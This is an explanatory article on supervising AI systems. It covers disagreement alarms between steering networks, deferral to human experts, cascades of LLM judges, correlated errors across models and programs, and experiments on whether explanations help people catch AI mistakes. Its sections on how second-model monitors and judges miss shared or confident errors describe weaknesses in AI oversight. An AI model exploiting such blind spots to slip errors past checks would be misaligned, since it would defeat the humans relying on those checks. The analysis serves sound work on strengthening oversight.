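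A disengagement is only a rough sign that the automation was failing. Tesla drivers interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) sometimes switched it off because they enjoy driving. Drivers can also fail to notice a mistake by Autopilot and so leave it on.

### How many alarms would be right?

Real driving contains far fewer disengagements than an evenly sampled test. If all 6,500 fell within the 420 hours and their six-second periods did not overlap, those periods make up about 10.8 hours, or 2.6% of the driving. Suppose also that the alarm misses 9.6% of the seconds in these periods and sounds falsely in 9.6% of all other seconds, although the published 9.6% is only the average of the two rates. In 10,000 seconds of driving, the result would be:

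| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement period | 235 | 25 | 260 |
| Other driving | 935 | 8,805 | 9,740 |
| Total | 1,170 | 8,830 | 10,000 |

Only 235 of the 1,170 alarms, about one in five, would be right. A device that never sounded would be right in 97.4% of seconds, so 90.4% accuracy on evenly sampled windows is a poor guide to how useful the alarm would be on the road. In an hour of driving, the alarm would be on for about seven minutes, and for more than five of those no disengagement would be near. The driver would hear fewer separate alarms than these counts suggest, because neighbouring seconds would often belong to one continuous warning. Some of the "false" alarms might also mark difficult moments that Autopilot got through. But a driver who repeatedly checks the road and finds nothing wrong has a reason to stop checking. A higher threshold would reduce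 the false alarms but miss more disengagements.

Fridman and colleagues also built a working version in a Tesla Model S. A large screen showed both systems' steering commands, and a red notice when they disagreed, less than 0.2 seconds after the camera captured the scene. The researchers report that it appeared to work reliably during an evening rush hour and warned the driver of several difficult situations, but they give no count of false or missed alarms.

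The researchers also used disagreement to find unusual situations in recordings and add them to the training data. False alarms matter much less for this purpose, because an engineer with a day to review a hundred clips can tolerate eighty useless ones to find twenty that show a real problem.

### Escalating when one system is unsure

A second system costs money to build and run, so designers often rely on the first system's own uncertainty. In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise leaves the case to someone else. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system as a classifier f and a selection function g, where g(x) is 1 if the system answers case x and 0 if it declines. Two numbers describe its performance:

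coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) × g(x)] / coverage

E stands for the average over all cases, y is the right answer, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A system that answers 80 cases out of 100 and gets 4 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv took a network's highest output score as its confidence and used labelled images to set the threshold for answering. On ImageNet, they could guarantee a top-5 error of at most 2%, with 99.9% probability, while the network answered almost 60% of the images. The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as the labelled ones, which is doubtful for a car on an unfamiliar kind of road.

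Sending a person the images on which ResNet was least confident might have worked as well as arguing machines on ImageNet. Fridman and colleagues compared disagreement only with random checking, because they assumed a black box that outputs only its final answer. Where a system does report its confidence, adding a second system is useful only if it catches errors that the confidence score misses.

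Selective prediction also ignores whether the person will do any better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, address this by training a classifier together with a "rejector", which decides who should answer. Ideally, the rejector passes a case to the expert when

max P(y | x) ≤ P(expert is right | x)

The left side is the probability of the most likely answer given the input x, and the right side is the probability that the expert gets the case right. Suppose a model's confidence is 70% on one chest X-ray and 90% on another. If the radiologist is right 60% of the time on X-rays like the first and 95% of the time on X-rays like the second, the model should answer the first itself and hand the second to the radiologist, despite its higher confidence on the second. An ordinary confidence threshold would do the opposite or treat both the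 same.

Training the two parts together also lets the classifier concentrate on cases the expert finds difficult. But it requires a record of the expert's past decisions and assumes she will perform as she did then. An arguing-machines alarm takes no account of her abilities, so it could send her the images she is worst at.

### Confident mistakes

The main argument for a second system is that the first may be wrong but highly confident. The steering network that mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking may show no uncertainty. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested language models on questions containing words whose intended definitions they lacked. When common words had been given new meanings, a model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

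Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, compared two signals that a language model's answer may be wrong, the model's own uncertainty and how improbable the answer's words are according to a second model. They scored each signal by the probability that it would rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions across many subjects, the second model's signal scored 0.73 and the first model's uncertainty scored 0.59.

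The advantage did not hold everywhere. On school mathematics problems the scores were 0.62 and 0.58, and on trivia questions without a supporting text the model's own uncertainty was slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.75. In one pair of models with almost equal accuracy, the second model's surprise scored only 0.42, while the first model's uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to shared gaps in the models' knowledge. They tested only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters.

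A model's consistency with itself and its disagreement with other models can be used together as signals. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, among answers a model gave consistently when asked repeatedly, the wrong ones drew more disagreement from other models than the right ones. Some earlier systems consulted a second model only when the first seemed unsure, which saves money but misses mistakes the first model makes confidently.

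### A cascade of AI judges

Many developers now use language models to judge other models' output, and they must also decide when to seek a second opinion. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade that starts with JEV, a cheap judge that returns a verdict and its probability but no text. If the probability is at least 0.9, the verdict stands. Otherwise, OpenAI's GPT-6 judges the case without seeing JEV's verdict.

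The cascade escalated 23% of 4,850 items. It was right on 90.2% of all items, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6 alone, at about a third of the cost. Spending the same amount on randomly chosen escalations gave 89.0%. The researchers calculated these results for many thresholds after collecting the data. In a separate test with the threshold fixed in advance, however, the cascade escalated 31% of 1,610 items and was still 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6.

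Escalating a hard case to another model or to a person does not make it easier. The items that JEV escalated were also hard for the second judge, GPT-6, which was right on only 75.0% of them, compared with 94.4% of the items JEV kept. As a result, more than half of the cascade's remaining errors were on escalated items.

How much a cascade saves depends on the first judge. With a weaker first judge, the cascade in *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had to escalate between 92% and 100% of items to meet its accuracy target. JEV was also more often confidently wrong when the worse of two answers was the more elaborately written one. No cascade can correct an error that both judges make, a limit that *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also stresses.

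No human takes part in this cascade. It can reduce the cost of automated checking, but its final authority is another black box.

### What the human still lacks

When an alarm sounds, the supervisor learns that a case deserves attention, but not which system is right, whether either is, or what caused the difference. Bondi and colleagues found that showing people an AI's answer as well can make them less accurate. Their participants did best, at 61.9%, when they knew that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. When they saw only its prediction, and the prediction was wrong, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, worse than guessing. They may have looked harder when told that the AI had deferred, and been inclined to agree with a wrong prediction when shown one.

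A message can influence people even when it gives no answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. An AI estimated how likely each of three causes was, and each cause had its own treatment. When the AI's estimate was likely to do harm, the screen showed "the model defers to you" instead of the estimate.

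On these decisions, clinicians without any AI were right 62% of the time and missed 31% of needed treatments. Those who saw the deferral message were right 55% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance, but they missed 42% of needed treatments, a statistically significant increase. Showing clinicians the bad estimates lowered accuracy further, to 50%. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral expressed no opinion, yet some may have taken it to mean that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that designers cannot assume people will decide as they would have without the AI.

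On the ramp, the safety driver would see a red notice that the systems disagree, and the steering display would show one turning right and the other left. She would still have to check the gap, the truck and the shoulder before the ramp ran out. An explanation from each system might help her choose, or it might persuade her of the wrong answer. Nothing on the screen would refer to the tar seam, but the alarm would mark the moment in the recording, so the engineer could start her erasures there the next morning.

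## What happens when both systems make the same mistake?

If both steering systems mistakenly follow a tar seam in the road, a disagreement alarm stays silent, and the driver may take the silence to mean the steering is correct. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call this false agreement, where two systems accept the same false claim and so neither exposes the other's error. How often it happens depends on each system's error rate and on how much their errors overlap.

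### How much can disagreement expose?

Suppose two systems judge a set of false claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that each wrongly accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and rises as the two systems go wrong on the same claims. The rate of false agreement is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Disagreement then exposes this share of the better system's errors:

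share exposed = 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂)

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the better system wrongly accepts 50 claims in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the other system accepts 5 of those and rejects 45, so disagreement exposes 90% of them. If the errors are correlated with ρ = 0.3, the rate at which both systems wrongly accept a claim (FA) is 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 0.025. Both systems then accept about 25 of the 50, and disagreement exposes only about 51%.

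| Correlation ρ | Both wrong, per 1,000 claims | Share of the better system's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 50 | 0% |

Both systems are equally accurate in every row, so a supervisor who knows only their accuracy can't tell how much the alarm is missing.

In the arguing-machines image test, ResNet was wrong on 25.2% of images and VGG on 29.0%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 7.3% of images. The published figures imply that both were wrong on about 20%, a correlation of about 0.65 between their errors. They gave the same wrong label on 10.7% of images, so the alarm missed those errors. On nearly half of the images that both got wrong, they chose different labels from the thousand available, which set off the alarm. The alarm therefore caught 58% of ResNet's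 errors. On a yes-or-no task with the same overlap, it would have caught about 20%, because two wrong answers would always match.

Fridman and colleagues were surprised that two networks with similar designs and the same training data "do not fail the same way". But the networks' failures still overlapped far more than chance would explain.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers relied on agreement between separately built systems long before neural networks became common. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs and takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs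 disagreed. Some engineers proposed testing such software by counting an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, but this test would miss any error the two versions shared.

The mathematical case for the method assumed that versions fail independently. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, at least two should fail together on about three inputs in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without discussing the task with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After the programs passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them on a million random inputs and compared their 241 yes-or-no outputs for each input with those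 of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Based on the published statistics, independent failures would have produced about 126 inputs on which two or more programs failed. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

The programmers made some of the same mistakes without copying one another. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at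 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as other programmers.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students rejected the result. They blamed a "casual programming process", student programmers, light testing and a small problem. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs in which identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted faults in the code but had not tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are different. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also found that failures were not independent.

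Knight and Leveson have been criticized for counting a joint failure even when the programs got different outputs wrong. This criticism matters more for alarms than for voting, because comparing the outputs would catch those cases. But each output was a yes or a no, so two programs that got the same output wrong must have given the same answer.

The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on independence, but it does not show that a second or third version is useless. They reported that a single version failed on about 700 inputs per million, and a majority of three on about 40. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, the majority would have failed on about one. Voting therefore reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 17, compared with the several hundred expected under independence.

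In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to agents running 23 models and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs used the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

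Writing programs in different languages often didn't stop them from failing together. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages that had each failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting helped here too, lowering the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, but the worst groups still failed 419 times.

### Better models, more similar mistakes

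Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

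Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for those shared features. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They had to correct for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82% by chance. A basic version of their measure is

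similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If these models matched on 91% of questions, the similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues compared each model with similarly accurate models from other developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and using an alternative architecture, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to prevent it.

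Similarity also biases models that grade other models. In the same study, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher marks than their accuracy explained. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct.

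Undetected errors can fall even as two systems' errors become more correlated, because better models make fewer mistakes. Suppose two systems each err on 10% of yes-or-no cases with a correlation of 0.3, and their successors err on 5% with a correlation of 0.5. Shared errors fall from 37 to 26 per 1,000 cases. But disagreements fall much faster, from 126 to about 48, and the share of each system's errors that they expose drops from 63% to 48%. A supervisor who measured progress by the drop in alarms would therefore overestimate it.

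Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth, when their errors have an average correlation of φ, is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With a correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the judges' errors may reflect ambiguous sentences. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimated that panels of people were about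 twice as independent as panels of models.

Mistakes in an answer key can also make models seem to share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked this for rough numerical estimates, where different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%, so a faulty key was not the main cause of the shared errors.

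### Fifteen models and a check for contradictions

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement directly in 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used five datasets, which included factual statements, reading questions and film reviews. The researchers read each model's judgment of a claim from its yes-or-no answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to tell true claims from false ones.

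With thresholds adjusted so that both methods accepted equally many claims, pairs of models wrongly agreed on 13.3% of false claims when judged by their answers and 9.1% when judged by the main type of probe. This improvement came almost entirely from the probes' greater accuracy. Agreement expected by chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlated errors fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Although the probes read the models' internal states, their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers. Disagreement between probes exposed only about two-fifths of the better probe's errors.

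Pairing models from different families, a common precaution, made little difference to false agreement. With the main type of probe, it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher for models from different families (8.9%) than for models from the same family (8.4%). The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing who made the models.

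Testing a pair of models for shared errors normally requires the right answers, which a supervisor rarely has. Gorbett and colleagues therefore looked for contradictions. They gave each model two claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and a program can detect this without checking which claim is true.

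Suppose two models see 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, they also both accept the true claim, so the check finds those 6. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both accept "more" and reject "less", their answers are consistent and look like agreement on the truth. Further analysis of the answers alone cannot reveal this error, because the answers would be the same if 61 really were the larger number.

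After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check found 30% to 78% of the false agreements in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. It found as little as 5% with probes trained on both claims of each pair, because this training discourages contradictions without removing every error. A low score may therefore mean that two systems share few mistakes or that they make the same mistakes consistently. Someone also has to write the opposing claims, which is easy for numbers but harder for a medical diagnosis or a steering decision.

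### What can reduce shared errors, and at what cost?

Training the second steering network in the Autopilot test on human drivers instead of on Autopilot would remove one reason for it to repeat Autopilot's mistakes, but it would require new recordings and might produce a less accurate network. Suppose the primary system errs on 5% of yes-or-no cases. A second system with a 10% error rate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the primary's, exposes about 25 of the primary's 50 errors per 1,000 cases and raises 101 alarms. With a 20% error rate and a correlation of 0.1, it exposes about 31 errors but raises 213 alarms, so the driver would have to deal with 112 more alarms to catch about six more errors.

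Developers can also choose existing models by measuring how different they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' responses to everyday prompts by how well a file-compression program could shrink them together. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for low similarity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The measure takes fairly little work because it needs no answer key, but choosing models this way leaves most of the errors in place.

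Both steering systems in the Autopilot test relied on a forward-facing camera, and a tar seam can look like a lane marking to any camera. A laser scanner could distinguish paint from tar by how strongly each reflects light, and a detailed map would show the lane without relying on the road surface's appearance. The extra hardware costs money, maps go out of date, and each new source can cause its own false alarms. Different parts can also fail from one physical cause. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because the same vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

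Having systems express their work in different forms makes shared mistakes somewhat less common. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications. When two translations into the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. With two different formal languages, the figures were 21.9% and 5.7%. Both translations still started from the same task description, so an ambiguity there could mislead both.

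Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. The model that had written the material reviewed it once in a fresh session, and a stronger-tier model from another company reviewed it once. Together they found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Building several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as building one (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026), but language models have made extra versions much cheaper.

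If every model fails on a share β of questions, no way of choosing among their answers can be right on more than 1 − β, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) notes in its study of 67 models. For open-ended mathematics and programming, β was above zero, and the correlations between pairs of models understated it by a factor of at least 2.5.

People can also audit a random sample of the cases in which the systems agreed. In the image test, about 14% of the agreed labels were wrong, so checking 100 of those images would probably have revealed the problem in an afternoon. Audits also supply the correct answers needed to calculate the error rates and the correlation for a particular pair of systems. Their main drawback is the human time they take, and they find most errors too late to prevent harm. An audit of 1% of cases misses about 99% of the individual mistakes.

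Reviewers can find more errors by starting with the agreed cases in which the systems were least confident. Gorbett and colleagues found that 23% of the least certain tenth of jointly accepted claims were false, compared with 10% of a random sample. But this ordering puts confident shared mistakes last, and the tar seam may be one of them. Reviewers still need a random sample to estimate how common shared errors are.

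Rarer errors take more audits to rule out. If 3,000 random audits find no error, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about one in 1,000. Regulators have aimed for no more than one critical failure per billion flight hours in airliners. Confirming that rate with the same confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a critical failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish such reliability, or show that separately written versions of a program fail independently at that level.

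For the car, an engineer could divide the recordings by situation and check many more merges than straight stretches of motorway. She could still report a fair overall rate by weighting each group by its share of the driving. But she has to know which situations to separate, and she would find the tar seam in a sample of merges only if enough of the ramps had one.

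## Do explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes?

An explanation, unlike an audit, should help a person catch a mistake before it takes effect, and many researchers have tested whether it does. They typically give several groups of people the same decisions to make. One group works alone, another sees an AI's advice, and a third sees the same advice with an explanation.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of this kind. People who had AI advice with explanations did clearly better than people who had no help (a standardised difference of 0.52), but only slightly better than people who had AI advice without explanations (0.09, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16). Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice itself.

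### What the averages measure

A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary:

standardised difference = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation

In a recent experiment on used-car prices, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 11.5 percentage points. A difference of 0.52 standard deviations would therefore be a gain of about six percentage points, and a difference of 0.09 would be a gain of about one point, or one more correct decision in every hundred.

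Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers did not report how they had assigned people to groups. Explanations added 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some cause for concern, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not significantly different from zero. The effect did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation: it was 0.11 for showing which features mattered, 0.07 for showing similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations.

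For a supervisor, the larger problem is that average accuracy does not measure how many mistakes people catch. The used-car experiment, which Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, shows why. The researchers asked 240 people to judge whether the prices in German car listings were reasonable or too high. An AI gave advice that was right for 75% of the listings, so a person's accuracy was

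accuracy = 0.75 × (share of right advice followed) + 0.25 × (share of wrong advice rejected)

Half the participants also saw a written explanation of the advice:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| All decisions correct | 62.4% | 65.4% |

Accuracy rose by a statistically significant three percentage points because people followed the AI's correct advice more often. They did not catch more of its mistakes, and the small fall in the second row could be due to chance. Anything that makes people agree more with an AI that is usually right tends to raise their average score, even a sign saying "Trust the AI". These participants would have scored 75% if they had agreed with the AI every time.

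Rejecting advice more often would not have helped Mishra and colleagues' participants either. When they overrode the AI, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one more than twice as often as the reverse. The explanations had not made them better at telling good advice from bad. Similarly, a safety driver who trusts the car a little more will interfere less at ordinary merges, but will also be less likely to take the wheel when the car follows a tar seam.

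### When the advice is wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked separately at cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. They noted that in earlier studies the AI was usually much more accurate than the people, who therefore had little chance of improving on it. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time and the AI alone 87.0%. People who had the AI's help and explanations reached 74.6%, so relying on the AI alone would have been more accurate.

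The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive, or answered questions from an American law school entrance test. They could earn a bonus, but not by simply copying the AI. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the researchers used LIME to find the words that most supported the AI's answer, and highlighted them. For the law questions, the explanation was a short argument written by one of the researchers.

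People who saw the AI's answer and confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Adding the highlights did not change their overall accuracy significantly (88%), but it made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same thing happened with the law questions.

Participants' comments suggest one reason. Across the versions of the study, 29 people said they used the explanations to skim the text, and only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. One book review, for example, began with praise and ended with complaints. If the explanation highlighted only the praise, a reader could easily stop there and accept the AI's mistaken verdict that the review was positive.

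For book reviews as a whole, however, the highlights improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after a few obvious mistakes. One participant said they followed the advice at first, got two answers wrong, and then read every review carefully.

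In some versions, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand. Participants rated these explanations as more useful than LIME's, but did not make significantly better decisions with them. Another version also highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less willing to accept doubtful advice, but did not significantly raise their overall accuracy. After deciding to distrust the AI, they still had to find the right answer themselves.

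LIME's highlights can be unfaithful to the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) ruled out that cause of failure by showing people the model's actual formula. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that added up an amount for each feature, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some people saw the formula, with either two or eight features, and others saw only the price it produced. The model's prices were the same for everyone.

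People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's prices, so they understood it. The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it did not account for how unusual that combination is. People who could see a formula stayed closer to the mistaken price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing a formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's price.

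Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had given people too much to look at. In their last experiment, some participants also saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The formula was a completely faithful explanation, and its short form was easy to understand, but it had drawn attention away from what people most needed to notice. A plain warning about the apartment was more useful, but someone had to know which apartments needed one.

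### Can the person check the answer?

In other experiments, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance when people were solving mazes (cited in Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023, *Dissenting Explanations*). An explanation of the answer to a maze can show a path through it, and checking whether that path goes through a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have proposed a general rule that would account for this. As Mishra and colleagues summarise it, explanations are most useful when people can use them to confirm or reject the answer. A path through a maze lets people do that, but a list of influential words usually doesn't, because it shows what affected the AI's answer and not whether the answer was right.

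Language models provide a good test because researchers can show people the same answer with or without something to check. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from an invented chatbot. Some answers came with reasons justifying the answer, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The reasons made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

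People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves than when there were no explanations. A reader can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the advice. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict and a certainty score, and people could open the two documents it had used. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

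When the verdict was wrong, people used it 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% with no explanation. Overall, they used more than a third of the wrong verdicts, even though the evidence was one click away. The differences between groups were not significant, so the explanations did not measurably increase overreliance. Warren and colleagues think this is because people could check the documents, and almost everyone did open at least one. However, all three groups had the documents, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without them. The explanations also seem to have replaced some of the checking, since 83% of people in the group without explanations opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

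Fok and Weld's rule fits most of these results:

| Task | What the explanation let people check | Effect on accepting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | The whole answer | Less |
| Factual questions, with links | Facts behind the answer | Less |
| Factual questions, with reasons only | Whether the reasons were consistent | More, unless they contradicted themselves |
| Fact-checking | Little that the documents did not already show | No significant difference |
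| Used cars | Little about the car that the listing did not already show | No significant difference |
| Beer reviews and law questions | Which words or arguments favoured the AI's answer | More |
| Apartment prices | The model's arithmetic, but not the apartment's value | More |
| Book reviews | Which words favoured the AI's answer | Less |

The book reviews are the exception. They had the same kind of highlights as the beer reviews but the opposite effect, so how easily people can spot the AI's mistakes without help seems to matter too. Knowing the result may also bias judgments of how checkable an explanation was. A fairer test would vary only how checkable the explanations are, within a single task. The experiment with links comes closest, but the links may have influenced people who didn't read the sources. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier work on linked sources, people opened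 at least one only 22% to 28% of the time.

The rule is also stricter than it first seems. A path through a maze proves the answer, but the car's stated reason does not prove that moving right is correct. The safety driver can check in the mirror that the truck it mentions is there, but the truck is only one of several considerations.

### Showing people the other side

If an explanation works as an argument for the AI's answer, a supervisor might judge that answer better after seeing an argument against it. Reingold and colleagues tested this with "dissenting explanations". When a second model gives a different answer, the person also sees that model's answer and reasons.

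In one experiment, 178 people read the same 20 hotel reviews, some genuine and some written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. The main AI was wrong about eight of them. One group saw only its predictions, and a second group also saw highlighted words that supported each prediction. A third group saw those words and then the line "Another model predicts", followed by the opposite answer and the words that supported it. People in the third group accepted significantly fewer of the eight wrong predictions than people in the second, but accuracy did not change significantly.

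A fourth group saw only the main AI's account of which words counted for and against the prediction. They accepted more wrong predictions than the group that saw a second model's case, so the result apparently depends on a different system disagreeing, not just on the extra reading.

It is less clear that the dissent helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. They agreed less with the main AI overall, and the unusual mix of reviews could have hidden a resulting loss of accuracy. For example, dissent might have made people reject 10 percentage points more of all predictions, right or wrong. With 12 right predictions and 8 wrong ones, rejecting more right predictions would lower overall accuracy by 6 points, and rejecting more wrong ones would raise it by 4. The net loss of 2 points would be hard to detect with about 45 people in each group. If the main AI were right in nine disputed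 cases out of ten, the same reaction would lower accuracy by 8 points.

The method also needs a second model that disagrees. The researchers chose all 20 reviews from the 10% on which their two models gave different answers. When both models give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to show, and the person may even take the agreement as further evidence that the answer is right.

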